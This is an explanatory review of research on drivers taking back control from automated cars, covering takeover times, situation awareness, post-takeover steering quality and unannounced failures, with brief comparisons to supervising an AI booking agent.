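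According to Lu and colleagues, Wright and colleagues (2016) found that experienced drivers regained awareness faster than novices after a transfer of control. In the clip experiment, people who drove more often also placed the cars and judged their speeds more accurately.

The table shows these times beside the average takeover time. The times are measured from different moments. Gold and colleagues timed drivers from the request, as did Zhang and colleagues. Lu and colleagues timed them from their first view of the road, and Samuel and colleagues from when they had to resume control.

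| What the person does or knows | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away from the non-driving task | 0.5 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Has hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Makes the first input | 2.72 s | Zhang and colleagues |
| Knows which lanes the other cars are in | about 3 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Checks a mirror | about 3 s | Gold and colleagues |
| Knows how many cars there are | about 7 s | Lu and colleagues |
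| Detects a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as someone who was driving | at least 8 s | Samuel and colleagues |
| Knows how far away the cars are | about 12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Judges small differences in speed | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |

The driver in the roadworks example has a nine-second time budget and an estimated takeover time of 3.3 seconds, and so has looked at the road for less than three seconds before the first input. That is about enough to know which lanes have cars in them. Spending the whole budget looking would give the driver about eight and a half seconds, still less than the 12 that people needed to place the cars accurately. The driver can brake for the barrier without knowing where every car is, but needs to know the distance and speed of the van behind to change lanes safely.

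### Watching decisions instead of making them

The drivers in these takeover experiments had looked away from the road, so gaps in their knowledge are not surprising. People can also lose awareness when their job is to follow what an automated system decides. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this in a navigation task. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules to make a decision or recommendation. They varied how much control the participants kept, then made the system fail so that participants had to decide for themselves.

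People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the system failed. Their loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while it was working. The delay was in deciding what to do, not in getting hands and feet back to the controls, so this situation is closer to office work than a motorway takeover is.

Endsley and Kiris considered several reasons why automation might reduce awareness. Operators may trust the system too much and stop paying attention, or the system may give them less feedback than doing the work would. Operators may also switch from active to passive processing, taking in a result instead of working it out themselves. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this switch was the most likely cause.

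Passive processing could leave someone unprepared to take over from the booking agent. A man who chooses a hotel himself compares several and learns why he rejected the others. If he watches an agent choose, he may read every page it opens without comparing the hotels. When the agent stops, he knows which hotel it picked but not what he would give up by changing it. If Endsley and Kiris are right, making him watch the screen would not fully solve this.

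Lu and colleagues cite two driving experiments that together give mixed support to the idea that doing a task keeps people better informed than watching it. Gugerty (1997) found that people who steered a simulated car with the keyboard remembered hazardous cars better than people who watched as passengers. But Mackenzie and Harris (2015) found that people detected hazards more slowly when driving than when watching a video. Driving may help people remember hazards they have already seen while taking up attention they could have used to spot new ones.

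Kaber and Endsley then tested which parts of a task people should keep. They divided control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. In batch processing, for example, the person generates the options and selects one, and the computer implements it. In supervisory control, the computer generates, selects and implements the options, and the person only shares the monitoring. Letting an agent find, choose and book a hotel is close to supervisory control.

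Thirty students tried these levels in a computer task. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and the students earned rewards for eliminating them before they arrived. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to plan. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation handed over full manual control three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the task froze three times while the students answered questions about what they had perceived, what it meant and what would happen next.

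The students dealt with the most boxes when they planned and the computer helped carry out the plans. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together, which Kaber and Endsley attribute to overload. Sharing a decision with a computer can therefore add work, because the person has to consider the computer's suggestions as well as their own.

The arrangement that works best while the automation is running can work badly when it fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. It also reports higher awareness when the computer selected the option, which does not fit well with the idea that people need to make decisions themselves to stay informed. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated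 Decision Aids* notes that few studies have systematically tested the effects of different degrees of automation, and that their results are somewhat mixed. The claim that passive users know less is plausible and has some experimental support, but how much less probably depends on which part of the task they gave up.

### Awareness and spare capacity

The evidence on whether drivers who know more respond faster and better is complicated, partly because awareness is not a single quantity. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a systematic review of 34 experimental papers in *Human Factors*, identifies 23 factors that influence awareness during a takeover. It groups them by whether they concern the driving task and the automation, the traffic situation, the individual driver, or the non-driving task. The review also examines which information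 drivers need for particular kinds of takeover. For instance, a driver whose lane is closed has to know about cars in the next lane, while one whose car can no longer detect the lane markings mainly has to know where the lane goes.

Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, separated awareness from spare capacity, which is how much a driver can handle minus how much the situation demands:

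spare capacity = task capability − task demand

Two drivers may know equally well that a van is approaching, but one may find the lane change easy while the other, who has less spare capacity, can barely manage it.

In a simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times on a two-lane motorway. Traffic ranged from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. While the car drove, participants did a memory task in which they watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when its position matched the one from zero, one or two steps earlier. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead, three beeps and a text message signalled that they should take over. They then had to change lanes to avoid it. Liang and colleagues analysed 466 of these takeovers.

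They measured awareness and spare capacity with questionnaires after each takeover and with gaze data. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict each driver's response times from characteristics such as age, experience and driving style, and tested whether adding awareness, spare capacity or both improved the predictions. The table shows how much each addition reduced the prediction error.

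| Response | Awareness added | Spare capacity added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button to switch to manual control | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) | 10.5% |
| First look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) | 10.1% |
| First conscious driving input | 5.6% | 11.8% | 14.0% |

Awareness helped predict the quick, reflexive responses. Spare capacity was the better predictor of the first conscious input, and adding awareness to a model that already included spare capacity did not significantly improve it. Even the best model's predictions of the timing of that input were typically off by about 1.1 seconds, so both measures leave much of the difference between drivers unexplained.

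Part of the result for reflexive responses is almost true by definition. One of the strongest awareness measures was how often the driver glanced at the road, and a driver who has been glancing at the road will be quick to look at it again. The best predictor of the button press was how alert drivers said they had been before the request, which doesn't measure what they knew about the traffic.

The result for spare capacity has a similar weakness. Drivers rated their own capability after the takeover, so responding slowly may have led them to give themselves lower ratings. Some of the gaze measures, such as how long drivers took to look at a side mirror, also cover the same few seconds as the takeover time they were supposed to predict.

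Endsley and Kiris found that people with low awareness made slower decisions, while Liang and colleagues found that awareness added little to their model of deliberate responses. The two results may not conflict, because Liang and colleagues did not ask drivers where the other cars were or how fast they were moving. Their awareness questionnaire also covered spare attention, which overlaps with spare capacity, so it may have added little information to a model that already included spare capacity.

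Drivers who took longer to take over also checked the side mirrors more, so some of them may have been better informed when they made their first input than drivers who responded faster.

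## How well people drive just after taking over

People who take over quickly may still drive badly, so researchers measure takeover quality (how safely and smoothly someone drives after resuming control) separately from takeover time.

In an emergency, drivers who have been using automation brake and steer more harshly than drivers who were in control all along. Even without an emergency, their steering can stay unsteady for more than half a minute after they take over. This is partly because their attention is slow to return, but they may also have to get used to the steering again.

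### Measures of quality

Cao and colleagues counted how many of the 71 papers in their review used each measure of quality. The table lists four of these measures.

| Measure | What it records | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Lane deviation | How much the car's position in its lane varies, usually as a standard deviation | 19 |
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to an impact, in seconds | 17 |
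| Peak acceleration | The hardest braking or the sharpest sideways movement | 7 for braking or speeding up, 5 for sideways movement, 3 for both combined |
| Collisions | How many drivers hit something | 7 |

Lane deviation is a good measure of how well someone drives after taking over if they only have to stay in lane. When a driver changes lanes to avoid an obstacle, the lane change moves the car much further sideways than any wandering does, so lane deviation tells us little about how well they drove.

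Peak acceleration shows how close the car came to skidding. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip, so researchers can combine them into one figure:

combined acceleration = √(braking² + sideways acceleration²)

A high value can mean that the driver panicked, but it can also mean that only hard braking could still prevent a crash.

Minimum time to collision reflects both how quickly and how well a driver responds. If a car is seven seconds from a stationary obstacle and the driver does nothing for three seconds, the minimum can't be more than four seconds, however well the driver steers afterwards. A study that finds low minimum times among drivers who respond slowly has therefore partly measured response time twice.

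Collisions are the easiest outcome to interpret, but an experiment with thirty drivers may not produce any. Where the experimenter put the other cars also affects whether a careless lane change ends in a collision.

### Five seconds or seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how much notice drivers need. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees sat in a car that drove itself at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while they did a visual search task on a tablet or the centre screen. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request.

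After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a crash. At the same moment, the driver's own car requested a takeover with a tone and a symbol. Half the drivers had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty. A comparison group drove the same route by hand and met the same crash without a warning.

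| | Automation, 5 s | Automation, 7 s | By hand, 5 s | By hand, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | not given | not given |
| Mean time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | not given | not given |
| Mean peak acceleration (SD), in m/s² | 6.81 (3.29) | 5.67 (3.94) | 2.89 (1.52) | 1.78 (0.46) |

Drivers with the shorter, 5-second budget responded more than a second sooner. Gold and colleagues conclude that they also responded worse, but peak acceleration is weak evidence for this. It was 1.14 m/s² higher in the 5-second group than in the other automation group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The published means and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 m/s² lower in the 5-second group to 4.0 m/s² higher, so the experiment was too small to show whether the shorter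 budget affected peak acceleration.

Drivers given 5 seconds braked more often and checked their mirrors and blind spot less than the other group. Three of them were overwhelmed and either stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had not put a car in the blind spot, so nobody could hit one there.

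Some of the harsh braking was unavoidable. If a driver brakes steadily and stops exactly at the obstacle, the deceleration needed is

a = v / 2t

where v is the car's speed and t is the time left to act. At 120 km/h, or 33.3 m/s, a driver who first brakes 2.06 seconds into a 5-second budget has 2.94 seconds left and must brake at 5.7 m/s². A driver who first brakes 3.10 seconds into a 7-second budget needs 4.3 m/s². In the roadworks example, the car is travelling at only 60 km/h and the driver has about 5.7 seconds left, so 1.5 m/s² is enough, which is gentle braking. A time budget that works in a traffic jam may therefore be far too short at motorway speed.

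The clearest result is that peak acceleration was higher after automation than when people drove by hand. It was more than twice as high in the 5-second condition and about three times as high in the 7-second condition, and both differences were significant. The mean was higher even for the automation group with 7 seconds than for the people who drove by hand with 5, although Gold and colleagues calculate that the automation group had more time left after its first input. Too little time to act therefore cannot fully explain the difference. But only five people drove by hand in the 5-second condition, so how much they differed from the people using automation is very uncertain.

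Drivers also differed much more from each other after automation. With 7 seconds, the standard deviation of peak acceleration was 3.94 m/s² after automation and 0.46 m/s² among people driving by hand. Some drivers probably handled the takeover about as calmly as an ordinary driver, while others came much closer to losing tire grip.

### Longer budgets and other tasks

An experiment with 28 drivers can easily miss a real effect, so reviewers pool results. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) examined whether the time budget, non-driving tasks, and the information drivers receive about the situation affect takeovers. Shi and Bengler (2022) note that this meta-analysis covers only Level 3, whereas the one by Zhang and colleagues mixes levels of automation.

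According to Liang and colleagues, both meta-analyses found that the time budget affects how well drivers take over as well as how fast. Longer budgets generally lead to steadier driving and fewer accidents, but Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then get worse. The evidence that the improvement levels off seems stronger than the evidence for the decline. They cite two studies in which very long budgets brought no significant further gain in safety, while for the decline they cite the argument that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

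The effects of non-driving tasks are much less consistent. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared such a task with a control condition. They concluded that the effects are large enough to matter in practice only when a task makes it hard for drivers to take over, for example because they cannot perceive the request or their hands are full.

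Looking at a screen sometimes impairs steering without delaying the takeover. In an experiment by Zeeb, drivers watched a video, read the news or wrote an email on a screen fixed in the car. None of these tasks significantly changed how soon they looked at the road, put their hands on the wheel or switched the automation off. But drivers who had been watching the video or reading the news kept their lane less well afterwards than drivers without a task, while those who had been writing an email did not. It is unclear why reading the news would impair steering but writing an email would not, so the difference may be due to chance or to some detail of the tasks.

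Holding a device worsens driving more consistently. Both Zeeb and Wandtner found worse driving after a task on a handheld tablet than after the same task on a mounted one. A driver who drops a tablet and grabs the wheel may start steering before they are sitting properly.

Mentally demanding tasks can help or hurt a takeover. Gold found that playing twenty questions had no significant effect on takeover time or quality, although drivers moved their eyes around less. In another experiment, drivers who were on the phone braked sooner than drivers with nothing to do. Radlmayr, by contrast, concluded that a memory task could impair takeovers about as much as a visual task, although collisions were more frequent after the visual one. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that such tasks occupy the attention a driver needs to understand the traffic but also keep the driver alert.

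### Forty seconds to settle

After taking over, a driver has to keep the car steady, whether or not there was an obstacle to avoid. In the simulator study *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how long drivers took to steady the car. Experienced drivers travelled along a motorway at 70 mph while the car steered and kept its distance.

Merat and colleagues compared the first minute of steering after the automation switched off in two drives. In one drive, it switched off after six minutes. In the other, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. Each time, the driver steered for a minute before the automation came back on.

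In both drives, the car's position in its lane varied very little for the first 10 seconds, probably because the automation had left the car well centred and the drivers had barely begun to steer. Between 10 and 15 seconds, the car wandered much more and the drivers made many more small steering corrections. Both measures settled after about 35 to 40 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph covers about 1.2 kilometres.

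An experiment that stops measuring after the first few seconds would therefore have missed the least steady part of the drive. But the drivers were not in constant danger during those 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues compared the drivers' steering with how the same drivers steered later in that minute, not with the steering of people who had driven by hand throughout. The drivers may also have steered less steadily than usual simply because they had nothing urgent to do.

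Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regained control better when the switch-off came at a fixed time, because they could expect it. The gaze data partly support this. Drivers looked fairly steadily at the centre of the road after the fixed switch-off, but after the other kind their gaze shifted between the road centre and elsewhere for up to 40 seconds. The average share of time they spent looking at the road centre was almost the same, at 72 and 73 per cent.

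The steering results are harder to interpret. The car wandered more when the automation had switched off because the driver looked away, but not significantly. Drivers made significantly more small steering corrections after the fixed switch-off. Merat and colleagues take this as a sign of better control, but Cao and colleagues report that a high rate of steering reversals indicates distraction.

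Besides expectation, the two drives also differed in where drivers were likely to be looking when the automation switched off. The gaze-based system always hands over control when the driver is looking away, while a timer will sometimes do so when the driver is watching the road. The gaze-based system did teach people to pay attention, and about half of them had learned to keep the automation on by the third switch-off. But it taught them by handing over the car at a bad moment, and Merat and colleagues do not consider regular switch-offs a practical alternative.

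### Relearning the steering

Drivers who have looked away need time to understand the traffic, and this could explain all the results so far. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested a different cause, which is that the car may respond differently to steering than it did when the driver last drove. Turning the wheel by the same amount has a larger effect at high speed than at low speed. Drivers normally adjust to this without noticing because they are steering while the speed changes, but they get no practice while the automation is steering.

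The researchers used an experimental car on a closed course. According to Kubota (2016), 22 drivers took part. Each of them drove for about 15 seconds along a straight and through a lane change, then let go of the wheel while the car steered itself back to the start. Russell (2015), in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, describes the steps for ten drivers whose steering changed:

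1. They drove the course four times with a steering ratio of 15 to 1, which means that 90 degrees at the steering wheel turned the front wheels by 6 degrees.
2. They drove it ten times with a ratio of 2 to 1, so that 12 degrees at the steering wheel had the same effect.
3. They drove it six more times with the original ratio.

Changing the ratio imitates a change in speed. For a car with neutral handling, the rate at which the car rotates for a given steering angle is

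rotation rate / steering angle = speed / (steering ratio × wheelbase)

Lowering the steering ratio from 15 to 2 makes the car respond 7.5 times as strongly to the steering wheel. If the response were proportional to speed, accelerating from about 9 to about 67 mph would have the same effect. Most real cars respond less strongly at high speed than this predicts, so few drivers would experience such a large change.

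The drivers knew about the change in advance and could try out the steering on the straight, but they still steered very differently at first. Russell shows data from one driver, who swung the wheel widely back and forth in the first altered trials and gradually returned to smooth steering over the ten trials. All the drivers corrected their errors in time to make the lane change.

Drivers also made errors when the familiar steering came back. They turned the wheel too little to complete the lane change and needed several trials to readjust. This after-effect is the best evidence that they had learned a new relationship between hand movements and the car's response. If they had merely been startled or inattentive, they would have had no reason to make the opposite error.

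The drivers were alert, had no other task, knew what was about to change and had a clear road in front of them, so slow attention cannot explain these results. Drivers can know that the steering is more sensitive and still misjudge how far to turn the wheel. By contrast, drivers needed no adaptation period after a change in steering torque, which is how heavy the wheel feels, so the problem seems to be how far they turn the wheel rather than an unfamiliar sensation.

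In Russell's experiment, the car's speed stayed the same, so drivers could not see that the steering had changed. In real traffic, they could see the road going by faster. *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*, by Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019), tested whether seeing this is enough to prepare them. Twenty people in a simulator watched the car steer itself round a bend for 10 to 12 seconds and then took over the steering for another 10. The researchers made the ground appear to move 50 per cent faster or slower than it should have, either before the takeover, after it or both.

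When the false speed was visible during manual steering, drivers steered too far into the bend if the ground moved fast and not far enough if it moved slowly. The fast and slow conditions differed in lane position by somewhere between 3 and 18 centimetres. When the false speed was visible only during automation, lane position did not reliably differ. Mole and colleagues think people who watched without steering had not adjusted to the speed they saw.

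Drivers might instead have adjusted during automation and then readjusted almost instantly when the speed returned to normal. Mole and colleagues consider this unlikely, because steering errors from a false speed take a few seconds to build up. But by their account, Russell's drivers needed one to two minutes to adapt, which is much longer than a few seconds. A driver who can see the speed after taking over may adapt faster than one whose steering ratio has secretly changed.

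### After a long time away

These experiments provide little evidence about long trips. The car drove itself for about 14 minutes in Gold and colleagues' experiment, six minutes at a time in Merat and colleagues' fixed drive, and 10 to 12 seconds in Mole and colleagues' experiment. None of them varied the duration to test whether takeovers get worse after longer periods of automation. A driver whose car has been driving itself for two hours may respond quite differently.

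A longer period of automated driving doesn't necessarily make the steering harder to relearn, because the difficulty depends on how much the car's response to steering has changed. A driver who hands over control in a traffic jam and takes it back on an open road ten minutes later may have more to relearn than one who has travelled at a constant 120 km/h for two hours. Losing driving skill over months or years is a separate problem.

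Drivers are more likely to become drowsy during long periods of automation. According to Jarosch and colleagues, experts expect automation to reduce fatigue from driving but increase fatigue from having nothing to do. A non-driving task could therefore improve the takeover on a long trip by keeping the driver awake. A short experiment would mostly detect the task's harm, since it might make a takeover after five minutes slightly worse.

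Research on ordinary driving suggests how a sleepy driver would steer after a takeover. Russell cites an experiment by Fairclough and Graham in which sleep-deprived drivers made fewer steering reversals than a control group but left their lane more often. A researcher who counted only steering corrections would think these drivers were steering calmly.

Taking over is harder for a driver who has just woken up than for one who is drowsy or has their eyes closed. People can be groggy for several minutes after waking, so a driver may have both hands on the wheel and still steer badly or misjudge the traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with their eyes closed responded more slowly, but that is a poor guide to how people drive after sleeping, since a person with closed eyes may be wide awake.

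### Simulators and real roads

Most evidence on takeover quality comes from simulators. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, explain that researchers use them to reproduce situations too risky to test otherwise. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so drivers may take risks they would avoid on a road. They also feel only part of the car's movement, which matters particularly for braking and steering. Gold and colleagues warn that their acceleration values may differ from real ones, even though their simulator moved with the simulated car.

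This objection weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between automation and driving by hand. Both groups used the same simulator and faced the same crash, so the lack of danger does not easily explain why one group's peak acceleration was two to three times the other's. The absolute value of 6.81 m/s² is much less certain than this difference.

Some studies on real roads use a car driven by a hidden person while the participant believes the car is driving itself. In one, which Jarosch and colleagues attribute to Marberger, people reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch the automation off, and people playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5. In a simulator, Eriksson and Stanton found a median of 6.1 seconds for people reading a magazine and 4.6 for people without a task. The gap is 1.5 seconds in both studies, although the comparison conditions differ. This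 supports the view that simulators correctly identify effects on takeover time, but does not show the same for effects on steering and braking.

Russell's experiment is the best evidence from a real car on how well people drive just after taking over. The drivers felt real forces and could have hit real cones. But they drove at low speed without traffic, in an experimental car whose steering changed far more than an ordinary car's would. So although the experiment is good evidence that drivers relearn the steering, it shows little about how dangerous that relearning is.

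A further objection is that scripted emergencies are rare on real roads. Gold's drivers met a crash within a quarter of an hour, had practised with the request beforehand and probably suspected that something would happen. An experiment like this measures how badly a takeover goes once an emergency has occurred. The risk per kilometre also depends on how often that happens:

collisions per kilometre = urgent takeovers per kilometre × share of them that end in a collision

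A car can be safe overall even if its drivers handle urgent takeovers badly, as long as those takeovers are rare enough. But if they are rare, drivers would be out of practice, which could make each takeover more dangerous.

The objection applies much less to Merat and Russell, whose drivers faced no emergency when they took over. Drivers could steer just as unsteadily after an ordinary takeover at a motorway exit. This would usually do no harm on an empty road, but if the car ahead brakes sharply 15 seconds after the takeover, the driver has to avoid it at the time when Merat's drivers were steering least steadily.

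## Noticing a failure that nobody announces

A driver who gets a takeover request doesn't have to notice independently that something is wrong. Level 2 drivers often get no request, and neither does anyone supervising an AI agent that has made a mistake and carried on. The average saving of half a second understates the value of a request because it excludes people who never responded. Not responding at all is the main danger when nothing signals the failure.

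People can miss a silent failure because they are not paying attention, or because they see what is happening and assume the automation will deal with it. On a test track, more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at, and nearly all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

### Watching for something rare

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people struggle to stay vigilant even for short periods when they supervise automation. Some drivers pick up a phone, while others keep facing the road but let their minds wander unintentionally, which happens easily when a task is monotonous.

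Reliable automation makes unannounced failures harder to notice. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes an "irony of automation": the better it works, the less attention drivers pay to the traffic and the system, and the less capable they are of resuming control. A driver who has looked up a hundred times and found nothing wrong has little reason to look up again. Drivers of a very reliable car also see so few failures that they hardly learn what one looks like, and they may also lose driving skill over the years. Researchers call the combination of reduced vigilance and too much reliance on the system "complacency".

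A more reliable car can still be safer overall, because it fails less often. Suppose a car fails once in 100 hours and its driver misses one failure in ten, or one every 1,000 hours. If engineers make the car ten times as reliable, but the driver becomes complacent and misses half of the failures, the driver misses one every 2,000 hours, which is only half as often as before.

### Eyes on the obstacle

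Victor and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Their main result comes from the 76 drivers in two of the experiments. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed these drivers' responses in detail from video.

The drivers sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a rural road at a test track near Gothenburg. The car appeared to drive itself at up to 70 km/h behind another car, with a safety driver in the back seat. The researchers had told all the drivers to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and had given examples of things the car might not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty drivers learned this in classroom training and the other sixteen from written instructions.

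The automation worked for 30 minutes. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder to watch the road. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

Then the car came over a crest, and a stationary object was visible in the lane about 200 metres ahead. The object was a garbage bag for some drivers and a car-shaped balloon for others. The car in front soon hid it again. About three seconds before the drivers would have reached the object, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed it. The drivers' own car did not brake or warn them.

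Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 per cent. All but one of the 76 drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so inattention in the final moments does not explain the crashes. None of the drivers who crashed braked, about half never steered, and a third hit the object without a hand on the wheel.

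Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers under this rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 others. These groups are small, so the rule could have lowered the crash share by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 25. Drivers who had to hold the wheel also did not start steering significantly earlier.

Pipkorn and colleagues reserve the term "silent failure" for a system that is not working as intended, so they would not apply it to this event, which involved a limitation the researchers had explained beforehand. The driver's task is the same in both cases, because the car gives no alert. If anything, the earlier warning about objects in the lane should have made the task easier.

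### Why the drivers waited

After the event, the drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 drivers with high trust. Another 26 had low trust, and four gave a rating in the middle. The table compares the high-trust and low-trust groups. Its times are medians, in seconds before the car reached the object, and a driver who never steered counts as zero.

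| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First visible sign of surprise | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not there already | 1.23 s | 2.40 s |
| First steering | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |
| Crashed | 21 of 46 | 0 of 26 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time. The drivers with high trust then steered 0.8 seconds later, and at 70 km/h a car travels about 16 metres closer to the object in that time. In terms of Endsley's three levels of awareness, they perceived the object but wrongly anticipated what would happen next. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

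A driver who trusts the car needs more evidence before concluding that it has failed. Suppose that a car which has detected an obstacle would already be braking in nine cases out of ten, and this car is not braking yet. A car that has missed the obstacle never brakes, so the lack of braking is ten times as likely if the car has missed it. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of a miss = old odds of a miss × 10

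A driver who thinks the car misses one obstacle in ten starts with odds of 1:9 and now has odds of 10:9, so a miss is more likely than not. For a driver who thinks the car misses one in a thousand, the odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1 per cent. This driver still expects the car to brake, and the car travels 19 metres during every second of waiting. Steering is nevertheless the better choice, because it does almost no harm and a crash does a great deal, but few people will work that out in three seconds.

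Pipkorn and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on what drivers see. An obstacle appears larger as the car approaches, and drivers who expect the car to brake wait until it appears larger still before they act. An experiment they cite, by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), supports this. When the car in front braked, drivers whose adaptive cruise control had silently failed braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control. Ordinary cruise control never brakes for traffic, so its users had no reason to wait for the car to brake.

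The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the table suggests. A driver who has just hit a balloon may report high trust because that would explain the crash, and Pipkorn and colleagues warn against treating the link as causal. Körber and colleagues (2018) provide better evidence because they manipulated trust instead of asking about it afterwards, and they found more collisions when trust was high.

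Inattention earlier in the drive may also have contributed. Tivesten and colleagues (2019) examined where the same drivers had looked during the 30 minutes before the event. About 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. These drivers were watching when the object appeared, but they may have lost track of what the car was doing and needed time to catch up. Expectation and inattention are hard to separate, since people who trust a car are also likely to watch it less.

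All 76 drivers used automation, so we cannot tell from the crash share how many would have hit the object when driving by hand. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared the two kinds of driving using other hazards. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time left before a collision, when supervising a hands-off Level 2 system than when driving by hand. Most drivers responded to hazards proactively when driving by hand.

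### Crashes on public roads

On 7 May 2016, a car with its automated control systems switched on collided with a tractor-trailer near Williston, Florida. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its report in 2017. Pipkorn and colleagues cite this investigation and two later ones as evidence that drivers in real traffic take their hands off the wheel for long periods.

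*Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports a similar pattern in investigations of Level 2 crashes. Investigators named the driver's overreliance on the automation as a contributing factor and criticised the misuse as foreseeable. Drivers also commonly misunderstood what the system could do or did not know which mode it was in.

The same preface describes a 2018 crash in the Phoenix area, in which an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian crossing the street. The backup driver was in the driver's seat but was watching television on her phone. Uber was testing a more ambitious system than Level 2. Supervising it was the driver's job, so even people who are paid to watch an automated system may not do so.

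Crash investigations can reliably show what a driver was doing, but they are a poor way to tell how much it contributed to the crash. If most Level 2 drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, most of those who crash will have done so too, even if it makes no difference to the risk. On the test track, where the researchers could compare drivers with and without the rule to keep their hands on the wheel, holding the wheel did not visibly help.

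Holding the wheel may matter more in other failures. When a car steers the wrong way, a driver already holding the wheel may correct it by reflex. In a study by Llaneras and colleagues (2017), which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, a car drifted out of its lane without warning. More drivers intervened successfully if the car had made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to watch the road.

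This limits what a driver-monitoring system can do if it checks only the hands or the eyes at a given moment. In the last two seconds before the garbage bag, such a system would have found almost nothing wrong with the drivers' gaze. Their behaviour over the previous half hour was more informative. Tivesten and colleagues found that drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road too little, stared fixedly at its centre, or responded slowly to reminders. The researchers already knew which drivers had crashed when they identified these patterns, so the patterns need testing on new drivers before anyone relies on them as a warning.

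### Assessors who kept watching

Some people keep watching even when nobody requires it. In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) studied eight driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority, whose work includes training new driving examiners. The assessors were experts in judging other people's driving, but not necessarily experienced users of automation.

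Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace at a dummy steering wheel, facing a screen that showed the road ahead. A hidden professional driver imitated a Level 3 system in real traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. The assessors thought aloud throughout, for 73 minutes on average. According to the instructions, they did not need to keep their hands on the wheel, their feet on the pedals or their eyes on the road while the automation was on.

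The drivers mostly kept watching anyway. They checked their mirrors, looked for the cause of each takeover request and stayed ready to drive. One said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work." They received 88 takeover requests between them and also took over 43 times without one, about once every 14 minutes. They often did so because the car was driving too slowly or leaving a large gap that would annoy other drivers.

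The assessors therefore treated a Level 3 system much as a careful driver would treat a Level 2 one, but there are several reasons not to expect this from ordinary owners. One assessor attributed his alertness to his profession, and another said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. The assessors were also thinking aloud about the traffic, which required them to look at it, and an experimenter sat beside them the whole time. They also knew that a person was imitating the automation.

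It is also unclear how free the assessors felt to look away. In the published paper, they had to be ready to take over when the system issued a takeover request, but in a 2025 preprint of the same study, Bazilinskyy and colleagues wrote that the participants' "primary task was to monitor the system". If the assessors understood their task that way, they were following instructions when they kept watching.

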